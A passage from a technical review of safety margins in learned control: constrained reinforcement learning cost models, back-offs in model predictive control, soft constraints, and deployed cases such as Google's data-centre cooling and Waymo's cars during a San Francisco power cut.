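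The labels were also unusually good, since a program generated them from the true cost and the recorded episodes came from an agent that had trained on it. The researchers then corrupted some labels and measured how far the distribution of learned costs was from the true one. On Goal, the dead-zone model's distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10 per cent of labels corrupted, close to the standard model's 42.7 with clean labels. At 30 per cent, the dead-zone model was slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers did not report the agents' returns or true costs with corrupted labels.

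A model's distance from the true distribution does not always explain its agent's behaviour either. On a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the two models were almost equally close to the true distribution (5.9 and 6.0), yet the standard model's agent exceeded the cost limit of 0.1, while the dead-zone agent kept its cost to 0.07.

### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

An agent can also misjudge cost because it cannot predict what its actions will do. Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan, which reduces the real experience they need but exposes them to the model's mistakes. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) proposed CAP, an early method for adding caution where such a model is uncertain, in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Control engineers similarly use model uncertainty to compute back-offs.

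For planning, CAP replaces the predicted cost c of each step with:

c + κu

The term u measures uncertainty, and κ sets its weight. In a small grid world, u is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given square. For a simulated running robot, several neural networks each predict the next state and estimate the uncertainty of their prediction, and u is the largest of these estimates.

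Ma and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, a sufficiently large penalty keeps every policy within the limit throughout training, with high probability. They acknowledge that no policy may satisfy the constraint once such a large penalty is added. For their 64-square grid, with four possible actions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives an error allowance of about 8.9/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given square. The largest possible error is 1, so the allowance exceeds it until n reaches about 80. Trying every action in every square that often would take about 20,000 steps, more than the 15,000 in the whole experiment.

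In practice they adjust κ after each round of training:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(C − d))

Here C is the true cost the agent has just incurred, d is the limit and α is a small step size. The rule has the same form as the update for the Lagrange multiplier, but λ increases the weight on all cost, whereas κ adds cost only where the model is uncertain.

One experiment compared a rule for adapting the penalty κ with fixed values of κ between 0 and 0.1 on 100 randomly generated grids. Without a penalty, the agent eventually matched the best possible policy but violated the cost limit most often while learning. Fixed penalties reduced both violations and return. They were too weak on some grids and too strong on others, so violations continued to accumulate even though the average cost was below the limit. The adaptive penalty came close to the best possible return with no violations on any grid.

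On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, CAP earned a reward of 1,456 and exceeded the limit in 1.7 of its 100 training episodes on average. PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,437 and exceeded the limit in 108 of its 1,000 episodes. CAP therefore had 64 times fewer violations in total, but its rate per episode was only about six times lower. CAP also learned from a tenth as much experience, largely because it plans with a model.

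The second task was a car race with a cost for every step in which the wheels skidded and a limit of zero.

| Algorithm | Training episodes | Return | Final cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| FOCOPS | 200 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |

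PPO-Lagrangian had no violations after the first 200 episodes, but its negative return suggests that it had largely stopped racing. CAP learned to drive but violated the limit in almost half of its episodes. With a limit of zero, κ, like λ, could never fall, so its update rule could not correct a penalty that was too large.

Comparing CAP with versions that fix κ isolates the effect of the penalty better, because every version plans with a model. On both tasks, κ values of 0 and 0.1 led to high costs and many violations, while a value of 10 often prevented the agent from learning to earn reward. The adaptive version balanced reward and cost better than any fixed value. Because the fixed-κ penalties also varied with uncertainty, the experiment supports adjusting caution during training but provides little evidence about whether caution should depend on uncertainty.

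The rule's feedback may also come too late or be too noisy, because κ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit and, in the two larger tasks, the algorithm estimates C from a single episode. If serious accidents are rare, most episodes will have a low cost and κ will drift down until a serious accident happens.

### Extra cost near recorded hazards

Gao and colleagues correct the underestimates with the extra cost mentioned earlier, in a method called MICE. It compares each new state with the ten most similar unsafe states that the agent met under its previous policy, and the extra cost depends on how close they are. The similarity of two states a distance l apart is:

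K = 0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

Identical states have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03 and to 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. To calculate the extra cost, the algorithm takes the square root of the sum of the ten similarities and rescales it. The extra cost is therefore concentrated near recorded hazards and almost zero elsewhere.

A factor β controls the size of the extra cost. MICE compares its cost estimates with the costs of episodes the agent has run, then raises β if the estimates were too low and lowers it if they were too high. It also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, where γ is 0.99 in the experiments. At the hundredth update this multiplier is 0.37, so the extra cost fades as training continues.

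Because the extra cost fades away, Gao and colleagues can prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but the proof assumes a finite problem in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Neural networks keep making random errors, so some underestimation could return once the extra cost is gone.

They also derive an upper bound on the cost after each update, in which the expected extra cost acts as a safety margin. If the extra cost over an episode is I, the true cost is at most d − I plus an allowance for the change in policy. With their experimental settings, this allowance is about 1,400 times the largest average change in expected cost that the update causes in any single state. A change of 0.01 would add 14 to a limit of 25, so the bound is too loose to determine how wide a margin needs to be.

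The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with six random seeds and a limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than a Lagrangian method and CUP, another constrained algorithm, and its returns were similar or higher. It was about as safe as Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and had higher returns.

The test most relevant to margins replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants gave lower returns than MICE, and the agent violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3, so a larger constant was not reliably safer. One likely reason is that adding the same number to every estimate doesn't help an agent tell a dangerous action from a safe one. But Lim and Yoo's uniform allowance reduced cost in their experiments, so the result may depend on where the algorithm adds the constant.

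A more targeted alternative trains two cost networks and uses the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. On Goal with the Point and Car robots, MICE had more accurate estimates, fewer violations and better returns.

Most of the evidence for targeted caution comes from experiments by the people who designed the methods. They chose the tasks and had more reason to tune their own algorithms than the baselines. A fair test against a uniform margin would lower the ordinary algorithm's limit until its true cost matched the new method's, then compare the returns. The experiment with limits of 18, 15 and 10 comes closest to this, but it covers only one task.

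All three methods also need some reliable information about true cost, either from labels or from the agent's own episodes. They can correct an estimate that is wrong in places, but they could not correct a cost signal that omits a particular danger.

### Harmful answers from language models

Developers can use the same approach to train a language model. A reward model scores how helpful each answer is, and a cost model trained on human comparisons scores how harmful it is. Li and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They compared PPO trained on reward alone with RLSF, the dead-zone method and Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the standard cost model.

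Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained model's answers with those of a reference model, which appears to be the model before this stage of training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which Gemini chose the trained model's answer.

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
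| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| Dead-zone method | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

The dead-zone method's win rate on harmlessness was 5.6 percentage points higher than Safe RLHF's, and its answers were no less helpful. Li and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness, since training on reward alone had already made the answers less harmful.

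The correlation cannot explain why Safe RLHF and the dead-zone method earned more reward than PPO, which trained only to maximise reward. PPO must have missed reward that was available. Its average cost was also already below zero, the limit in the paper's formulation, so the constraint would not have changed a perfect learner's behaviour. Safe RLHF and the dead-zone method both ended about 3 units below that limit. The differences between the methods therefore come from how well they trained the model and cannot be used to estimate how much helpfulness a stricter limit would sacrifice.

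A model can win a comparison because its answer is slightly more careful, even when both answers are harmless, so the win rates don't show how many harmful answers were avoided. Measuring how much a margin reduces performance here would require training the same model under several cost limits and counting the harmful and useful answers it no longer gives, including useful answers lost when it refuses harmless requests.

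## Tightened constraints in learning-based control

Model predictive control is a common way to run a machine close to its limits. At each step, the controller uses a model of the machine to predict what a sequence of commands would do over the next few steps, called the horizon. It looks for the sequence with the best predicted performance that keeps every prediction within the limits. It then applies only the first command, measures the result and plans again. In learning-based control, the model comes at least partly from data.

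Because the limits apply to predictions, a controller that plans for exactly 800 kelvin, when that is the limit, will exceed it whenever its model predicts too low a temperature. If errors in both directions are equally likely, this happens about half the time. Engineers use back-offs to absorb these errors. In simulations of lasers, reactors and batteries, the performance lost to back-offs ranges from almost nothing to more than a fifth of the output.

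### Computing a back-off

The simplest way to tighten a constraint is to test the model on data it was not trained on. Engineers record how far each true value exceeds the predicted one, then subtract a high percentile of these differences from the limit.

In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) applied this method to a laser that heats a steel plate. In 25,280 test predictions, the 95th percentile of the shortfall was 13.2 kelvin, which they rounded down to a back-off of 13. They counted only errors in the dangerous direction; counting both directions would have given 18.5 kelvin, nearly half of the 40-kelvin range in which the laser has to operate.

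However, a back-off changes how the controller behaves, and therefore which errors it meets. Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, deal with this by simulating the whole controller repeatedly. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It can also generate many different versions of a plant that are all consistent with the data. The procedure has four steps:

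1. Run the controller without back-offs on 1,000 of these simulated plants.
2. For each limit and time step, find the value that 90 per cent of the runs stay below. The initial back-off is the difference between this value and the value that the controller's model predicts.
3. Multiply all the back-offs by a common factor, run the simulations again and count the runs that stay within every limit from start to finish.
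4. Raise the factor if too few runs succeed and lower it if too many do, then repeat from step 3.

Sixteen rounds took between two and a half and seven hours of computing, all before the controller started work. Simulating the controller together with the plant makes the back-offs smaller, because the controller corrects many errors before they grow. To allow for the limited number of simulations, the method requires a slightly higher success rate in simulation than its target. For 99 per cent confidence in a 90 per cent success rate, 91 to 93 per cent of the runs had to succeed.

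When engineers know only the standard deviation of the errors, they can use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a large error whatever the shape of the distribution. For errors that average zero and a permitted violation probability p, its one-sided form gives a back-off of √((1−p)/p) standard deviations. The table compares this with the back-off for normally distributed errors.

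| Permitted probability of violation | Back-off for normal errors | Back-off for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 standard deviations | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.9 |

If the laser's errors had a standard deviation of 8 kelvin, for example, limiting the risk of violating the constraint to 5 per cent would require a back-off of 13 kelvin assuming normal errors, or 35 kelvin using Chebyshev's inequality. The larger back-off would leave only 5 kelvin of the operating range.

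Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023), in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, argue that the Chebyshev bound is too coarse for most distributions. Their controller instead learns its back-offs during operation. It records whether the system stayed within each limit under the current back-offs, estimates how the probability of staying within the limits depends on them, and adopts the smallest back-offs that meet the required probability. In simulation, it performed better on average than three existing methods, although it needs less knowledge of the system and its disturbances.

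The method has to learn partly from violations, and it controls only how often they occur in the long run. It is therefore better suited to limits that a system may occasionally exceed, such as a comfortable temperature range in a building, than to limits where one violation could destroy the equipment.

### A limit that matters only at the peaks

In the laser experiment, the laser follows a fixed path across the plate, and the controller chooses the laser's power every 0.125 milliseconds. The highest surface temperature should stay between 760 and 800 kelvin. The main danger is at sharp corners, where the laser returns to metal it has just heated. A neural network predicts the highest temperature for each of the next five steps.

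Halilovic and colleagues ran the controller on three paths with the enforced limit at 800 kelvin, then again with it at 787. They counted violations of the real 800-kelvin limit both times. Each run had 320 steps, and the figures leave out the first few, while the plate was heating up.

| Path | Highest temperature (K) | Steps above 800 K | Mean power (W) | Steps below 760 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
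| Vertical lines | 805.8 to 796.3 | 1 to 0 | 13.82 to 13.82 | 14.8% to 14.8% |
| Spiral | 802.7 to 799.5 | 5 to 0 | 14.40 to 14.36 | 23.2% to 23.2% |
| Diagonal lines | 801.4 to 791.8 | 1 to 0 | 13.64 to 13.58 | 35.8% to 36.8% |

The back-off ended the violations and reduced mean power by less than 0.5 per cent. But mean power is a poor measure of performance here, because the aim is to keep the temperature in the right range. The share of steps below 760 kelvin is a better measure, and it rose by only one percentage point on one path. On that path, the controller also adjusted the power more sharply, by an average of 0.79 watts per step instead of 0.58.

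The loss is small because the upper limit affects the controller only when the temperature peaks. The back-off lowers this limit, which cuts off the peaks and leaves the usual operating temperature unchanged. The controller's objective also penalises power, which discourages running hotter than the lower limit requires.

The same fact helps explain why a 95th-percentile back-off stopped every violation. About one in twenty predictions in the test data was too low by more than 13 kelvin, but an error of that size causes a violation only if the controller is planning for a temperature close to 787 kelvin at that moment.

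Still, the back-off was only just wide enough, since the temperature on the spiral exceeded the enforced limit by 12.5 kelvin. Each result also comes from a single run with a single trained network. With a retrained copy of the network and no back-off, the temperature reached 802.7 kelvin on the vertical path and 798.0 on the diagonal. Retraining changed the highest temperature by about 3 kelvin, almost as much as the back-off did on the spiral. Three short runs also cannot establish a low rate of violations, and Halilovic and colleagues acknowledge that the back-off has no formal guarantee.

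### Limits that restrict output

Back-offs reduce performance more when output depends directly on running close to the limit. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* tested the same algorithm on two simulated processes, and the results were very different.

In the first process, cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural food colouring, over 240 hours. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 milligrams per litre, and the ratio of product to bacterial mass must also stay within a limit. In the second process, a chemical reactor must stay below 420 kelvin and hold no more than 800 litres.

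The agent has one neural network that estimates future reward and a separate network for each limit that predicts the worst violation of that limit in the rest of the batch. It looks for the action with the highest estimated reward among those predicted to stay within the tightened limits. The researchers used simulations to find the smallest back-offs that kept the probability of violating any limit during a batch within the permitted level.

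| Process | Permitted probability | Batches with a violation | Final product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 1% | 82% to 1% | 0.169 to 0.166 | 1.8% |
| Chemical reactor | 10% | 44% to 9% | 680 to 532 | 22% |

The reactor lost twelve times as large a share of its product as the cyanobacteria process, although its safety requirement was much less strict. The main difference seems to be how much each process had to change to comply. In the cyanobacteria process, most violations were of the nitrate limit and so slight that the nitrate curves with and without back-offs look almost the same unless the plot is enlarged. A small back-off cut the violation rate from 82 per cent to 1 per cent.

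In the reactor, almost all violations were of the temperature limit. Without a back-off, the agent exceeded it in 41 per cent of batches. A predictive controller that did not account for uncertainty exceeded it in 66 per cent and made even more product, 714 units. Hotter operation evidently increased output, so the agent made less product when it had to keep a margin below the limit.

A plant that must keep its violation rate below 10 per cent cannot use the policy that makes 680 units, because that policy violates a limit in 44 per cent of batches. The 22 per cent loss therefore results from meeting the requirement with this algorithm, not from excessive caution. A wider back-off, for a violation rate of 1 per cent, would have reduced output further.

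Training also used negative back-offs, which loosen a limit. For the cyanobacteria, the agent started with a nitrate limit 500 milligrams per litre above the real one, and the algorithm gradually removed the difference. This probably let the agent learn the process before the limit became strict, and so avoid the overly conservative behaviour that agents often develop when trained under a cost limit of zero.

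A limit can also restrict a process for most of its duration. Hirt, Höhl and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Predictive Control Parameters via Bayesian Optimization for Battery Fast Charging*, simulated a lithium-ion cell with a maximum voltage of 4.2 volts. The controller charges at the highest permitted current until the voltage reaches its limit, then reduces the current just enough to keep it there. From that point, any back-off from the voltage limit slows charging.

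Hirt and colleagues deliberately gave a battery-charging controller an inaccurate model, with parameters up to 50 per cent off. Before tuning, the controller exceeded the voltage limit after about 12 minutes. The researchers then used an optimiser that simulated complete charging sessions to choose back-offs for seven levels of charge. The tuned controller stayed within the limit but charged the battery more slowly.

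The best back-off was large at first and shrank as the battery filled. A cell charges only while its terminal voltage is higher than its open-circuit voltage, which rises with the level of charge. If the back-off had stayed large, the two voltages would have met before the battery was full, and charging would have stopped. A constant back-off can therefore make a full charge impossible.

### Back-offs from too little data

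Bradford and colleagues also worked with the cyanobacteria process, but their controller had to learn how the process behaves from a small set of measurements. They allowed a violation in 10 per cent of batches and added a requirement that nitrate be below 150 milligrams per litre at the end. Some versions of the controller used a fixed model, while another updated its model with each new measurement during the batch. The table gives the back-offs averaged over time.

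| Controller | Initial data points | Back-off on nitrate (mg/L) | Back-off on product relative to biomass (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 50 | 205.8 | 0.022 |
| Fixed model | 60 | 34.2 | 0.008 |
| Fixed model | 100 | 38.8 | 0.003 |
| Updated model | 50 | 54.0 | 0.007 |

With 50 data points, the back-offs were three to four times as large for the fixed model as for the updated one. The fixed-model controller reduced the nitrate supply early to ensure it met the final requirement, and its average objective, which is mainly the final amount of product, was more than 30 per cent lower.

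The wide back-offs cannot explain all of this loss, because the fixed model was also less accurate and its controller would probably have chosen worse actions even without them. The search for the right back-offs also failed. Without any back-off, the controller stayed within the limits in all 1,000 simulated plants. It therefore needed no back-off by the method's own test, and the search could not find the point at which violations became too frequent.

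That test was wrong. When Bradford and colleagues removed the back-offs and ran the controller on the simulation standing in for the real plant, the controller exceeded the nitrate limit. The method's guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process describes the uncertainty correctly, and with so little data it apparently did not. The same model therefore led to both poor performance and a misleading assurance of safety.

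Adding ten data points reduced the nitrate back-off by 83 per cent. If errors had shrunk with the square root of the number of samples, as in sampling theory, the reduction would have been about 9 per cent. Bradford and colleagues say that the smaller data set had too few points in the regions that mattered most for control, so the extra points probably filled that gap. The next 40 points did not reduce the nitrate back-off further, although output continued to improve.

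The width of a back-off is also a poor guide to performance. The updated model had a wider nitrate back-off than the fixed model with 60 points (54.0 compared with 34.2), but its average output was higher because it chose better actions as the batch progressed.

### Errors that grow over the horizon

A controller that plans several steps ahead needs a back-off for each step, and errors in early predictions affect later ones. Suppose each prediction can be wrong by up to e, and an error is multiplied by a from one step to the next. After N steps, the total error can be as large as:

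e × (1 + a + a² + … + aᴺ⁻¹)

If e is 2 kelvin and a is 1, the bound is 10 kelvin after 5 steps and 40 kelvin after 20. A back-off of 40 kelvin would use up the laser's whole operating range, and the planning problem would have no solution even though the laser can operate safely. With feedback that halves the error at each step, a is 0.5 and the bound never exceeds 4 kelvin. Leaving future corrections out of the bound can therefore make a controller far too conservative.

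Reaching 40 kelvin also requires every error to have the same sign. If the errors were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 kelvin each, their total after 20 steps would have a standard deviation of about 9 kelvin.

Halilovic and colleagues tested what happens when errors build up in a learned model. They compared their main network, which predicts all five steps at once, with one that predicts a step at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. On recorded data, the step-by-step network's error grew from 29 kelvin at the first step to 80 at the fifth, while the error of a network that predicted all five steps together stayed at about 15.

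The step-by-step controller never exceeded 800 kelvin, even without a back-off, because its network usually overpredicted temperatures. However, it kept the laser's power too low, and on the diagonal path the temperature was below 760 kelvin in 64 per cent of steps and fell as low as 693. Counting only violations of the upper limit would have made this controller look safer than the more accurate one, which slightly exceeded 800 kelvin on all three paths before it had a back-off.

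Accumulated error only partly explains this conservative behaviour. The step-by-step network also lacked an important input, the temperature of the metal along the path ahead, and its error was already about twice as large at the first step.

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a similar failure in robots that move through crowds. The robot predicts where each pedestrian might be, and the range of possible positions widens the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, these ranges soon cover every route, closing the last gap as in the doorway example. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although people walk through similar crowds without difficulty.

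This became known as the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions for each pedestrian would not solve it. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot until people make room, as they do for each other. A robot that treats pedestrians as moving obstacles does not account for this, so it needs a model of how people and robots adjust to one another.

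### Soft constraints

When a tightened limit makes the planning problem infeasible, the controller still has to do something. The usual remedy is to make the constraint soft, which means allowing a violation but subtracting a penalty for it. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard form. The requirement g(x) ≤ 0 becomes g(x) ≤ ε, where ε is zero or more, and the controller maximises:

predicted performance − ρ₁ε − ρ₂ε²

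The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ determine how strongly the controller avoids violations. Suppose that each kelvin above the limit would improve performance by 0.3. If ρ₁ is 0.5, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the controller exceeds the limit only when it has no alternative. If ρ₁ is 0.2, it exceeds the limit even when it could stay below it.

In convex problems, any ρ₁ greater than the Lagrange multiplier λ gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. The multiplier is the performance gained per unit the constraint is loosened, which is 0.3 in this example.

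A squared penalty alone does not prevent unnecessary violations, because it is almost zero for very small ones. With ρ₁ at zero and ρ₂ at 0.05, the controller would exceed the limit by 3 kelvin, the point at which another kelvin adds as much penalty as performance. Designers often combine the linear and squared terms, using the linear one to prevent unnecessary violations and the squared one to discourage large ones.

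Capone and colleagues use a squared penalty but avoid this problem in another way. Their controller first looks for a plan that satisfies the tightened limits exactly. If none exists, it allows violations at the first step, then at the first two, and so on until a solution exists. The limits on the remaining steps stay hard.

A soft constraint works well with a back-off, because violating the tightened limit need not violate the real one. If the real limit is 800 kelvin and the controller treats 787 as a soft limit, a temporary overshoot of 5 kelvin raises the temperature to only 792. The back-off then provides room for emergencies as well as for model errors. A larger overshoot would still break the real limit, so softening the constraint guarantees that the controller can find a plan, but not that the plan is safe.

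Designers can also choose which limit to soften. Halilovic and colleagues kept the laser's upper limit hard, because excess heat can damage the material, and softened the lower one. The plate starts cold, so a hard lower limit would have made the problem infeasible from the first step.

### Lost performance from safety filters

The performance losses from a safety filter come from the safe actions it rejects and the replacements it applies. There is no loss if the controller already acts safely and the filter classifies its actions as safe.

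*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* points out that the safe action closest to the proposed one is not necessarily the best. Suppose a robot can move in any direction and its controller commands it to drive forward at 1 metre per second, but a wide obstacle blocks the way. Stopping changes the command by 1 metre per second, while moving sideways at the same speed changes it by 1.4. A safety filter that picks the closest safe action therefore stops the robot. If the controller keeps repeating its command, the robot will stay stopped indefinitely, even if a short detour would take it past the obstacle.

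The settings of a control barrier function also affect performance. Suppose the function is the distance to a wall, and the filter lets that distance shrink by at most a tenth at each step. A robot 1 metre from the wall then needs at least 22 steps to come within 10 centimetres of it. If the filter let the distance halve at each step, the robot would need at least 4. Both settings prevent a collision if the model is accurate, so the filter's design causes the loss of performance in the slower approach.

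Schoellig and colleagues explain that planning further ahead enlarges the region in which a predictive filter can confirm that an action is safe. For example, if a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the filter requires a plan for coming to a complete stop, the filter can approve speeds of up to 10 metres per second with a 2-second horizon and up to 20 with a 4-second horizon. When the model is uncertain, however, a longer horizon gives errors more time to accumulate and requires wider back-offs at the later steps. Lengthening the horizon therefore helps only if the model is accurate enough or feedback keeps the errors small.

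### When a better model reduces the margin

Sometimes a margin wide enough to prevent violations would leave no usable operating range. In the laser study, the first network learned only from smooth paths, which were spirals and straight lines back and forth. On the diagonal path, which has a sharp reversal, it predicted a temperature 91 kelvin too low. The true temperature reached 851 kelvin and stayed above the limit for 22 steps. Lowering the enforced limit by that overshoot would have put it at 749 kelvin, below the bottom of the operating range.

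Halilovic and colleagues then replaced some of the smooth training paths with paths that had many sharp corners, keeping the total amount of data the same. They did not include the diagonal path itself. The overshoot fell from 51 kelvin to 1.4 kelvin, which a 13-kelvin back-off could cover.

The new network was less accurate on smooth paths because it was trained on fewer of them. Its average error was 59 per cent higher than the first network's on the vertical path and 78 per cent higher on the spiral. The first network had caused no violations on these two paths, so the violations that the back-off later removed there were a side effect of the new training data.

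The new data also reduced performance more than the back-off did. On the diagonal path, the new network raised the share of steps below 760 kelvin from 19 to 36 per cent, and the back-off added one more percentage point. The new network's predictions on that path were 9.3 kelvin too high on average, which had much the same effect as an additional margin. Measuring only the effect of the back-off would have missed most of the performance lost to caution.

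An engineer could not have chosen the safer network by comparing average accuracy. In tests with random laser power on the diagonal path, the first network had an average error of 13.0 kelvin and the new, safer one 14.2. Random power seldom brings the laser to a sharp corner while the metal is close to its upper temperature limit, but a controller that holds the temperature between 760 and 800 kelvin does so regularly. Engineers therefore need to measure a model's errors in the conditions the controller will create, or the back-off they compute will be too small when the metal is near that limit.

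Controllers can also reduce their uncertainty by staying in familiar conditions. In one version of the bioreactor controller, Bradford and colleagues added a penalty for actions whose results the model could not predict well. The average nitrate back-off fell from 36.2 to 23.3 milligrams per litre, but output also fell slightly. The controller needed less margin because it avoided some of these unpredictable actions, including some that would have produced more.

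For the battery, adjusting the controller's model worked better than adding a back-off. Hirt and colleagues let the optimiser change one of the model's resistances, and the battery reached its maximum charge about 10 minutes earlier than with the tuned back-off. It charged almost as quickly as with the original controller, which had exceeded the voltage limit. The adjusted resistance was higher than before around half charge, where the original violation occurred, and it was not closer to its true value everywhere. The higher resistance made the controller more conservative at that point while still allowing fast charging elsewhere.

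However, more of the optimiser's trial runs exceeded the voltage limit when it adjusted the model than when it adjusted the back-off. The trials were simulated, so this did no damage, but on a real battery engineers would have to weigh faster charging against repeated overvoltage during tuning, or do most of the tuning in simulation first.

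## Safety margins in deployed cooling systems and driverless cars

Companies that run learned controllers on working equipment rarely publish both a cautious rule and its effect on performance. Google has published both for its data-centre cooling, where the caution reduced energy savings. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published both for its cars' behaviour at traffic lights without power, where the caution contributed to a traffic jam.

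### Data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment, and human operators checked and applied them. Two years later, a new version began applying its settings directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints. A controller at the data centre checks the settings against its own constraints before applying them.

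The system discards any action it isn't confident about, and the local controller can reject any that remain. The engineers also deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this is a trade-off between risk and energy savings.

At launch, the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical average. Nine months later, it used about 30 per cent less, which was about a fifth below its level at launch. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They describe widening the operating range as a future step, so most of the improvement probably came from better decisions within the original range. With better predictions, the system may also have discarded fewer actions for lack of confidence, which would have narrowed that part of the margin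 automatically.

The weather may have helped too. The nine months included a winter, and one operator said the system had learned to use cold conditions to produce colder water with less energy.

Google didn't publish the savings that a wider operating range would have allowed, so these figures don't show how much the safety margin reduced savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier system saved around 40 per cent, but the ten-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of that reduction. The systems differed in more than their operating range, since people checked every recommendation the earlier one made. The figures may also cover different data centres and periods.

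Gamble and Gao also don't give the temperature limits or say how much narrower the range was, so outsiders can't calculate the width of the margin or tell whether a narrower one would have been just as safe.

### Confirmation checks during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had just begun operating, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

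During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for assistance that a backlog built up. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo later told a City Hall hearing that about 70 people at a time assist its entire fleet, as CBS News reported in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 for each person.

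The city received 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes text messages in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one car had blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 6 p.m.

The 63 reports are fewer than one for every 100 dark signals crossed. In a test of a single car, a wait at one signal in 100 would look like a small performance loss. The harm arose because many cars waited at the same time. For a rough calculation of how quickly this can happen, suppose that 1,000 cars share 70 remote staff and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can answer 140 requests a minute. The figures are invented, except for the number of staff in the first, second and fourth rows, and they ignore chance variation.

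| Situation | Driving time between requests | Remote staff | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 60 minutes | 70 | 8 |
| Power cut | 5 minutes | 70 | 300 |
| Power cut, more staff | 5 minutes | 100 | 91 |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 10 minutes | 70 | 48 |

During the power cut, each car requests help 12 times as often, but the number of stopped cars rises by a factor of about 36 because the staff can't keep up. Most simulated benchmarks would miss this. The Safety Gym experiments, for example, test one robot at a time, so its pauses don't delay others. As with the faulty scale in the item-selection example, the errors were not independent, because a single event made hundreds of cars uncertain at once.

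Stopped cars can also block one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Similarly, on 4 July 2026, other robotaxis queued behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that the queue stretched into a nearby park as human drivers slowly realised they had to overtake. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion.

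Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with unlit traffic lights more decisively, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead called for backup remote operations, which is closer to the third row.

Neither remedy would be enough if the cars had lost all contact with the staff. CBS News reports that the mobile data network also failed, which Waymo does not mention in its own account. Waymo reports the number of signals crossed, but not the number of requests, the length of the waits or the degree of uncertainty that triggers a check. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 63 stops the cautious rule caused.

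### Assertive driving and school buses

Waymo had started to make its cars less cautious before the power cut. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. One passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture, a mild version of the freezing robot problem.

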